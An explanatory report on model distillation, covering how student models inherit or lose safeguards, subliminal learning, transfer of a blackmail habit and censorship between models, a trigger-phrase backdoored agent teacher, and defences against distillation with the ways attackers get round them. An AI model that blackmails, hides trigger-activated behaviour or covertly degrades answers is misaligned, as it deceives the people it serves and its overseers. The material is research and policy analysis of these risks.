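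Later Chinese models have done better on some tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak, but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks without malicious framing. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards as brittle.

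These results show that the Chinese models are easier to misuse, but not that distillation is the reason. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested the American models with their classifiers on and the Chinese models without any, because people who download the Chinese models would run them that way. Z.ai has also been accused of distillation, yet its model resisted jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI tested. The developer's safety work evidently matters a good deal.

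### Students compared with their starting models

A better test compares a student with the same model before distillation. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama 3.3 70B with the student that DeepSeek made by training it on R1's answers. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Its R1 student | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3-mini |
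|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (broad safety policies) | 52.9 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 51.6 | 70.1 |
| MITRE (cyberattacks) | 27.1 | 22.3 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 82.2 | 49.6 | 95.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The student was less safe than Llama on all four tests. It was also less safe than its teacher, R1, on AIR-Bench and the code interpreter test, so it did not simply copy R1's level of safety. But Llama had few safeguards to lose in some areas, and it was far less safe than o3-mini on every test.

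DeepSeek made R1 itself from V3-Base, mainly through reinforcement learning. R1 was much less safe than V3 on the code interpreter test but safer on AIR-Bench. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found R1 significantly less safe than V3 on some kinds of request, including those about chemical and biological weapons. Training a model to reason can apparently weaken its safeguards even when no stronger model writes the reasoning it trains on.

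The loss can also be small. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared how well all six of DeepSeek's students and their starting models recognised risky content in Chinese. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.0% after distillation, then rose to 83.1% with extra safety training. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) also describes safety training that made R1-style models refuse harmful requests they had previously answered. A developer who releases a distilled model with weak safeguards has therefore usually skipped a step that would have helped.

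### How much of the loss comes from fine-tuning?

Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed this for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 using harmless datasets, including Dolly, which has human-written answers.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with distillation on the same Dolly questions. Fine-tuning trained small models on the human answers alone, while distillation also trained them to match the token probabilities of a larger model from the same family. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models then complied with.

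| Student | Test | Before training | Human answers only | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Both methods made every model less safe. Distillation was clearly worse than the other method for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench, but the two differed little in the other four comparisons.

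Formatting sometimes mattered more. These models trained on text with special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers from the distillation data, Gemma's figure on SORRY-Bench fell from 51.4% to 19.2%. They attribute the difference mainly to the student's format. But the figure was 18.3% when only the student saw the markers, so the large increase required both the teacher and the student to see them.

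In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) came closer to what a follower would do. They collected 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on them for about $12. The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of adversarial prompts, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for Llama before training. This is strong evidence that training on a teacher's harmless answers doesn't pass on its refusals. But Jahan and Sun did not train a copy of Llama on medical answers written by people, so fine-tuning in general may have caused the increase. The teacher was also not very safe to begin with.

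### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described a case of this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues explain and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists without telling it about cats. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a control student trained on numbers from the same model without the cat instruction, which rules out the possibility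 that training on any number lists would cause the change.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), it also occurs when the teacher writes code or reasoning traces. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) that a student can also inherit misalignment, meaning harmful goals or behaviour, from unrelated data.

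According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start with the same weights, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training loss.

A simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose that training on a trait has moved the teacher's weights by a small step *d*, in the direction that lowers the teacher's loss fastest. On some unrelated input, let *J* be the list of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on the output. The teacher's output has changed by J·d. To match it, the student moves its own weights by a multiple of (J·d)J. The overlap between the two steps is then

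(J·d)J · d = (J·d)²

which is never negative. For example, take a model with two weights, and let *d* be (1, 2) and *J* be (1, −1). The teacher's output changes by 1 − 2 = −1, so the student's step is proportional to (−1, 1). Its first weight moves the wrong way, but its second moves the right way, and the overlap is −1 + 2 = 1. The student has moved slightly towards the trait just by matching the output on unrelated data.

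If the student starts with different weights, its *J* differs from the teacher's, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be negative. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the effect and covers only small steps.

In practice the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose rank limits how complex the change can be. With a teacher that favored wolves, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. For the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when they removed the introductory instruction that the student had seen during training, and the wolf rate fell to 12.9%. These experiments used small open-weight models. The effect was more reliable in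 GPT models, but OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service trains them.

Subliminal learning is probably not a concern for someone who distils Claude into Qwen or DeepSeek, because the student starts from different weights than the teacher. It is more relevant to a company that distils its own models, such as Xiaomi, whose specialist teachers started as copies of the student they later taught. Egan and colleagues offer such companies a way to find an inherited trait without knowing what to look for. They compare the weight changes caused by several of the teacher's datasets, since the trait appears in all of them while the task skills vary. Removing the direction these changes share suppressed animal preferences with almost no loss of performance.

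### Habits that cross between model families

Other traits can pass from teacher to student even when the two do not share a starting model. The evidence comes mainly from *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team studied three odd habits of Gemini models: expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told they were wrong, doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

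The team fine-tuned copies of the Gemini 3 Flash base model on answers to the same 10,000 prompts, changing only which model wrote the answers. Negative emotion was lower than after Gemini's usual training and varied little with the teacher. The other two habits persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not when the answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, or from Kimi or GLM. The team notes that subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because Flash and Pro have different starting weights.

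Deleting the examples related to a habit had almost no effect on it. Prompts that led to role-play made up about 5% of the set, and removing them left the blackmail habit in place. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemini's answers with another model's eliminated it. Date confusion also persisted after the 7% of prompts where an answer mentioned a date were deleted, but disappeared when another model's answers were used. After deletion, the student may still generalize from the rest of Gemini's answers to these situations, whereas replacement answers train it to respond differently.

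Arthur Conmy repeated this work with open-weight models from different families in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026). Gemma 4 31B blackmailed almost every time in a similar test. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed 26% of the time after training on Gemma's answers to ordinary prompts, up from about 5%. Removing the role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26%, while having another model rewrite the answers to those prompts reduced it to 9%. Blackmail did not transfer to a small Qwen model, so students don't always inherit a teacher's habits.

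Conmy's experiment on censorship bears directly on the White House's claim. Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of documented facts in questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. Llama 3.2 3B denied about 1% before training on Qwen's answers and about 35% afterward, even though Conmy had removed the only 4 of 20,000 examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive about China. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma lowered Llama's rate to about 5%.

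Political habits can pass from teacher to student, which makes distilling an American model a less likely cause of a Chinese model's censorship. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. A student of Claude would more likely inherit Claude's franker answers, and its developer would have to train them away. Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe answers fits this explanation.

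Good habits seem to transfer in the same way bad ones do. *Imprinting* (2026) taught students ordinary tasks using versions of Qwen3-32B that were either more or less willing to accept harm. The students' decisions shifted in opposite directions, though the effect was weaker with Mistral teachers. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a student of a cautious agent chose a reversible action in 83% of trials, compared with 1% for the untrained baseline. The student may have simply imitated its teacher, since the researchers had not filtered out examples of caution. In the same study, another teacher learned to act destructively only when given a trigger phrase, and its students did not inherit this behavior.

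### Copying good behaviour on purpose

A follower could ask a closed model dangerous questions and train on its refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, using about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts, but its students became less safe. The share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. A small rise for Llama 3 8B was not statistically significant.

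One cause was probably that o1-mini often gave a careful partial answer instead of refusing. A model that judged the data classified about a third of the replies this way. A small student may learn from these partial answers to engage with dangerous topics without learning where to stop. Removing them lowered the rate of unsafe answers for two of the student models, but the students still got worse at mathematics.

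Reasoning traces cause a similar problem. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students trained on R1's safe answers still produced harmful ones, because some of the reasoning behind those safe answers wavered or included dangerous details. A closed provider's hidden reasoning might be better, but a follower can't buy it.

Developers with more control over the teacher have had more success. *SafeSteer* (2026) used on-policy distillation from a teacher that the researchers had altered to refuse nearly every request. The students became safer without learning to refuse harmless requests. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desired traits and then on conversations that demonstrated them. The conversations instilled the traits robustly, even in situations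 unlike those in training.

A model distilled from Claude or GPT might therefore inherit some of its teacher's general manner and caution, but its developer shouldn't count on reliable refusals. Those need their own data, careful filtering, and testing after the last round of training. A large distillation campaign could collect enough data, since Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged as many exchanges every 25 minutes as Zhang and colleagues used in total. If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the refusals, as CAISI warns about open-weight models in general.

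## Can a provider stop its outputs from training a rival?

A provider can withhold part of its model's output, change the output so that other models learn poorly from it, or try to keep distillers from buying it. Researchers have tested the first two approaches on small models. Most of what outsiders know about catching distillers comes from the providers.

### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI already hide their models' raw reasoning and offer at most a summary. How well this works depends on how much more a student model learns from worked solutions than from bare answers. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured this difference by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on the outputs of three commercial models. The table shows the percentage of problems the student then solved on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a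 set of competition problems.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The providers withhold raw reasoning, so these traces were presumably step-by-step solutions that the models wrote for the user. They accounted for nearly all of the gain on GSM8K. On MATH they added only one to five points over training on answers alone, probably because the student was too weak to learn much more. The student reached only 15% on MATH even after training on the full reasoning of an open-weight teacher, the 7B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. On GSM8K it reached 57% with that small teacher, slightly more than with any of the commercial models.

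The student learned less from summaries than from full traces, but summaries still raised its scores noticeably. It generally learned least from bare answers. Summarising therefore reduces what a distiller gains but doesn't eliminate it, and honest customers can no longer check the model's reasoning.

Hidden reasoning has also been partly exposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* in September 2026. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, which is the same reduction.

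This is the best result any provider has reported, but Anthropic calls the evidence early, and it can count only the extraction it detects. The extraction that remains could still be useful. One percent of the 190 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September would be 1.9 million, more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its six student models, though many exchanges yield no usable example. The effect on honest users seems small. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but adds that Anthropic may charge customers for legitimate requests that it blocks by mistake.

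### Withholding token probabilities

Withholding token probabilities rules out standard on-policy distillation, but it does little to stop someone from training on the model's text. It also deprives honest developers of a convenient way to see how confident the model is.

In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a very small Qwen3 model on GSM8K, raising its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then used it as a teacher for a copy of the original model. The copy recovered 12% of the improvement when trained on the teacher's scores for only the most likely tokens, 56% with the scores for every token, and 96% with the teacher's written solutions. These shares correspond to accuracies of about 9%, 27% and 43%.

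The experiment shows that a student can recover nearly everything from text when the provider withholds all probabilities. It doesn't show that text always teaches more than probabilities, because in the first two cases the student saw scores only for text in the prompts, never for a solution as the teacher wrote it.

### Sampling text that teaches badly

Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed a more ambitious defence, antidistillation sampling (ADS), in 2025. The provider changes how it picks each token, so that the text remains useful to a reader but is bad training material. In the notation of Allouah and colleagues, the provider replaces the model's probability *p* for an output *y* with

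p′(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−λ v(y))

where *v* is the output's value to a student and λ sets the strength of the defence. To estimate *v*, the provider uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, in place of the rival's student. It calculates the direction in which training on *y* would move the proxy's weights and the direction that would most improve the proxy at the task. The value is high when the two directions agree.

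These calculations are slow, so Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper measure of value, log p − log q, where *q* is the proxy's probability. An output is valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy does. Substituting this into the formula gives their own defence, called product of experts (PoE):

p′(y) ∝ p(y)^(1−γ) · q(y)^γ

Here γ takes the place of λ. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the proxy gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With γ = 0.65, the provider samples from probabilities of about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. The text moves towards what a weaker model would have written, which leaves the student less to learn but makes some of the customers' answers worse.

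Allouah and colleagues tested both defences on DeepSeek's 7B model distilled from R1, with Llama-3.2-3B as the rival's student. A passive student weighted every trace equally. An adaptive student, trained only on traces the passive student also had, estimated how useful each trace was and gave the better ones exponentially more weight. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
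|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, PoE | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH, ADS | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH, PoE | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

ADS looks impressive against the passive student, but against the adaptive one on GSM8K, it lowered the accuracy of both the provider's own model and the student by about five points, while nearly tripling the time needed to generate text. PoE did slightly better with much less computation. These results probably overstate the protection, because a real distiller could do more than reweight traces.

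Accuracy also doesn't capture some of the harm to customers. ADS filled some solutions with meaningless repetition, while PoE's were usually shorter and easier to check. Allouah and colleagues also examined a method that rewrites reasoning traces after the model finishes them. Its developers had reported that it cut a student's GSM8K accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6% without reducing the teacher's. But in the training data they released, rewriting had shortened the median trace from 240 words to 2, so the defence apparently worked mainly by deleting the reasoning.

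### How many questions may the attacker ask?

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim such as "this defence lowers the student's accuracy by 40%" means little unless it specifies the attacker's query budget (the total number of requests), data budget (the number of different questions) and interface (what the customer can send and what comes back).

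Earlier tests usually let the attacker ask each question only once, which treated the two budgets as one. But good questions are hard to find, as Lambert pointed out, while repeating one adds only the price of another answer.

Libon and colleagues repeated the original test of ADS with the same 5,231 GSM8K questions. Deleting repetitive passages from the traces was enough to restore much of the student's lost accuracy, without extra requests. When they also allowed twice as many requests as questions, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest of the five settings they tested.

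They propose a fairer budget for the comparison. If a defence lowers a model's accuracy to 70%, an honest customer who needs a correct answer must ask about 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 times on average, or more if some questions are much harder than others. There is no reason to assume that a distiller would ask less often. With this budget, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings too, because those settings make honest customers ask more often and so raise the budget.

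The protection ADS gives depends as much on the interface as on the budgets. Some services let customers write the beginning of the model's reply. Letting them write even one word raised the student's accuracy by about five more points, and when the budgets were also larger, ADS had almost no effect at any of the five settings. Anthropic removed this feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A provider that still offered the feature and relied on the original ADS results would have much less protection than it thought.

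### Paraphrases, wrong answers and shorter replies

Simpler ways of altering text have done no better. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, had a teacher model, Qwen3-14B, answer 10,000 questions on mathematics, programming and general tasks, then applied nine versions of various defences to the answers and fine-tuned a student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each resulting set. Each question was asked once, and the student trained on whatever answer came back. The table gives the student's scores in percent on mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (HumanEval+), and its rating out of ten for conversation (MT-Bench). The last column shows how much each defence lowered the teacher's own scores, averaged over the three tests.

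| Defence | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation | Loss to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | none |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% of answers made wrong | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% made wrong | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% made wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 9.8% |
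| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Removing the reasoning steps from answers was the only measure that made a large difference, and only in mathematics. A program usually contains its own logic, so a student model can learn from it without an explanation. Deliberate errors harmed customers more than the student. Making 30% of the answers wrong lowered the teacher's mathematics score by 23.5% and the student's by less than 2%.

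Jiang measures protection by dividing the defended student's score by the undefended student's, without subtracting what the student had scored before training. If the student had started at 65% in mathematics, for example, a defence that blocked all learning would still have produced a ratio of 0.96. Some defences may therefore look useless because the teacher had little to teach.

The result for removing the working is also odd. The teacher's own mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, yet deleting the steps from a finished solution shouldn't change the answer. The deletion probably lost or garbled many answers as well, which would make the defence look more effective, and more harmful to the teacher's accuracy, than it is. Commercial providers that hide reasoning still deliver the answer intact.

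### Why agents are hard to protect

An agent that books a flight or repairs software has to send exact commands to other programs. The provider can hide the agent's reasoning, but paraphrasing or corrupting the commands would break the customer's task. Customers can often check whether the task succeeded, so a distiller can discard failed attempts.

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) showed in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* how much a model can learn from another model's actions without seeing its reasoning. They recorded successful runs by the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 and removed the reasoning. A smaller model then practised the same tasks as both teacher and student, writing its own reasoning in each role. It saw hints based on the recorded actions only as the teacher. Training rewarded success and kept the model's behaviour in the two roles similar,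 so that it learned to manage without the hints.

The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3-8B on a travel-planning test and a simulated shop's customer service.

| Training | Travel planning | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Fine-tuning without the teacher's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 23.5 |
| Fine-tuning with the teacher's full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 29.1 |
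| Practice with hints from actions, best version | 44.1 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, the source of the actions | 45.0 | 51.3 |

The student without access to the reasoning did better than the student that had it, and almost matched DeepSeek-V3.1 at planning trips. All three versions of the method beat ordinary training on the full reasoning, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best version.

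Hiding a model's reasoning still protects against weaker students. An 8B Llama model failed every task at first, even with hints, and the researchers had to fine-tune it on the teacher's reasoning before the method could work. A 4B Qwen model also did best on unfamiliar search tasks after training on the full reasoning. Chinese laboratories have much stronger base models than these, so they probably depend less on seeing a teacher's reasoning.

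According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, revealed two defences. Anthropic summarised the reasoning between actions, and in some sessions it silently added fake tools to the model's instructions. The fake tools may contaminate a distiller's data, but neither defence hides the model's real actions.

### Marking the text

A provider can also watermark its text so that it can later recognise a model trained on that text. In the watermark that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key and the preceding text select part of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours those tokens. If half the vocabulary is selected each time, unmarked text uses the selected tokens about 50% of the time. If a student trained on marked text uses them 51% of the time, a sample of 10,000 tokens would contain about 5,100 of them,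 only two standard deviations above the expected 5,000. In 100,000 tokens, the excess would be more than six standard deviations, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

A weak watermark has almost no effect on honest users, but it doesn't prevent distillation. It also doesn't show how the developer got the text, since a student model could pick up OpenAI's mark from ChatGPT answers on the web. A separate key for each customer could help, though rewriting the text with another model would probably weaken any mark. Jiang recommends watermarks as more promising than altering answers, but did not test them.

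### Finding the accounts and checking the customers

A single request from a distiller looks like any other, so providers have to look for patterns. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and volumes typical of a large company. The agencies also want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records, because distillers spread their requests over many services.

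The volume of requests from an account can be a poor sign of distillation. In the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic described to two senators, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than an ordinary programmer might send. The provider has to notice that the accounts belong together, for example from shared payment details or similar timing. No provider has published a test of how often it detects such links. According to SecureWorld, competing laboratories have no established way to share this information, and the agencies do not say who should organise the sharing.

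Checking customers' identities would make it harder to open thousands of fraudulent accounts, but it would also cause delays and reduce privacy for everyone else. It would do less to stop resellers, since a customer who passes the check can still sell access to others. It also can't stop companies from buying old conversations, which is how SenseTime allegedly obtained Claude's text. No public evidence shows how much distillation such checks prevent.

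### Secretly giving suspects worse answers

The agencies' most controversial advice is to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that this advice applies when providers are highly confident that a request is malicious, and that providers should not tell the user. If distillers knew, they could switch to another account. According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest less thorough reasoning, different but correct solutions, and changes of style.

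The experiments give little reason to expect much from the last two. Paraphrasing had almost no effect in DistillGuard, and Guha and colleagues deliberately collected 16 solutions to each question. Providing less thorough reasoning is more likely to work, but it also does more harm to anyone wrongly suspected. The countermeasures may not stay secret, since the NSA, CISA and FBI themselves report that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect them.

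When distillers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and the detector catches 90% of distillers while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest accounts. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 999 honest customers. Large companies are especially likely to be wrongly flagged because their heavy, repetitive use can resemble a distillation campaign. Honest customers can complain or go elsewhere if the provider openly blocks their requests, but if it secretly gives them worse code, they may blame their own instructions or never notice the errors.

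The agencies say providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes to the answers they receive. But a provider may not recognise these testers, because a researcher who sends thousands of similar questions from a new account can look just like a distiller. Some evaluators prefer not to identify themselves, so that they test the same model the public uses. If the provider secretly weakened its answers to these testers, their published results could make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

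## Can law and government policy restrict distillation?

Distillation is not in itself illegal, according to a Reuters article in AsiaOne, so providers rely mostly on contracts to restrict it. OpenAI bans using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without its permission. If someone breaks these terms, the provider has several possible legal claims, but all are weak against a company in China.

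### Suing a distiller

A provider's simplest legal claim is breach of contract, which covers a company that opens accounts to train a competing model. But if a reseller opened the account and later sold the transcripts, the company that trained on them may never have agreed to the provider's terms. The provider would also have to show how much money it lost and collect damages from a company that may have no assets in the United States.

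American courts also disagree about how far a contract can restrict the use of material that copyright does not protect. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database of telephone listings, although it assumed copyright did not cover the listings. But in 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, which collected and sold public posts. The judge held that X could not use its terms to give itself something like a copyright in its users' writing.

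Providers have rarely enforced these terms. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic* (May 2026), Nathan Lambert could name only one prominent case of a provider restricting a company's accounts before the recent cases involving Chinese companies. American companies also distil each other's models. At the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, Musk answered "partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

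Copyright gives AI developers even less protection against distillation. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), a case about an image whose owner had named a machine as its sole author. Most of a chatbot's answer has no human author. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer, so even if a copyright existed, OpenAI probably couldn't enforce it.

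Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if someone takes it by improper means. It permits reverse engineering, and a provider can hardly call an answer secret after selling it. But the law may treat collecting answers in bulk differently. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), a federal appeals court held that a rival's use of a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could request a single quote. Just Security still calls it a novel question whether model outputs collected in bulk qualify as trade secrets. Hidden reasoning traces seem the best candidate, because providers try to keep them secret.

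The last option is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer did not break this law when he searched a police database in exchange for money, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers probably doesn't break it. Someone who uses false credentials to get around a ban has a weaker defence, and according to Just Security, this law may fit the campaigns better than trade-secret law. But American prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone in China to trial.

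Existing law is therefore more useful against fake accounts and evasion than against the training itself.

### What the US government has done

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283, a bill to list and sanction distillers | 15 April | Approved by a House committee; not law by mid-November |
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | 23 April | In effect, but only directs federal agencies |
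| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | June | In effect |
| Talks with Chinese regulators in Chengdu | July | No concrete Chinese commitments |
| Advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI | 8 September | Advice to companies, with no penalties |
| AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill on voluntary standards | 22 October | Proposed |

Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments in the memorandum, NSTM-4. The government will tell American companies who is distilling their models and how, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) quotes the memorandum as saying that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In June, the White House's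 *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form security partnerships with willing companies, partly to counter distillation.

The September advisory fulfilled some of these promises by naming companies and recommending defences. Providers have a harder time coordinating because they are competitors. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share little information about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. It recommends a joint statement from the two federal antitrust agencies, like the one they issued on cybersecurity in 2014.

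The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add penalties for foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks". The State Department would have 180 days to determine which entities had done so, and would publish a list of them. A committee of agencies would vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. The president could also freeze their American assets.

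The bill defines an attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of three things: get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit such training. In the version introduced in April, which the committee later amended, any foreign person who does this counts as an "entity of concern", whatever country they live in. A European student who paid for an account honestly but trained a small model in breach of the terms could technically qualify. The bill covers only foreigners, so it would not apply to xAI.

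The April version would also have done little about past campaigns, because it limits the Entity List vote to attacks after the government completes its first assessment. The vote is due 210 days after the bill becomes law, so if the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover only about 30 days of conduct. The president could still impose sanctions for earlier attacks.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding it to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

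The AI Cyber Defense Act is much milder. It would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance against distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models develop.

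### China's reply

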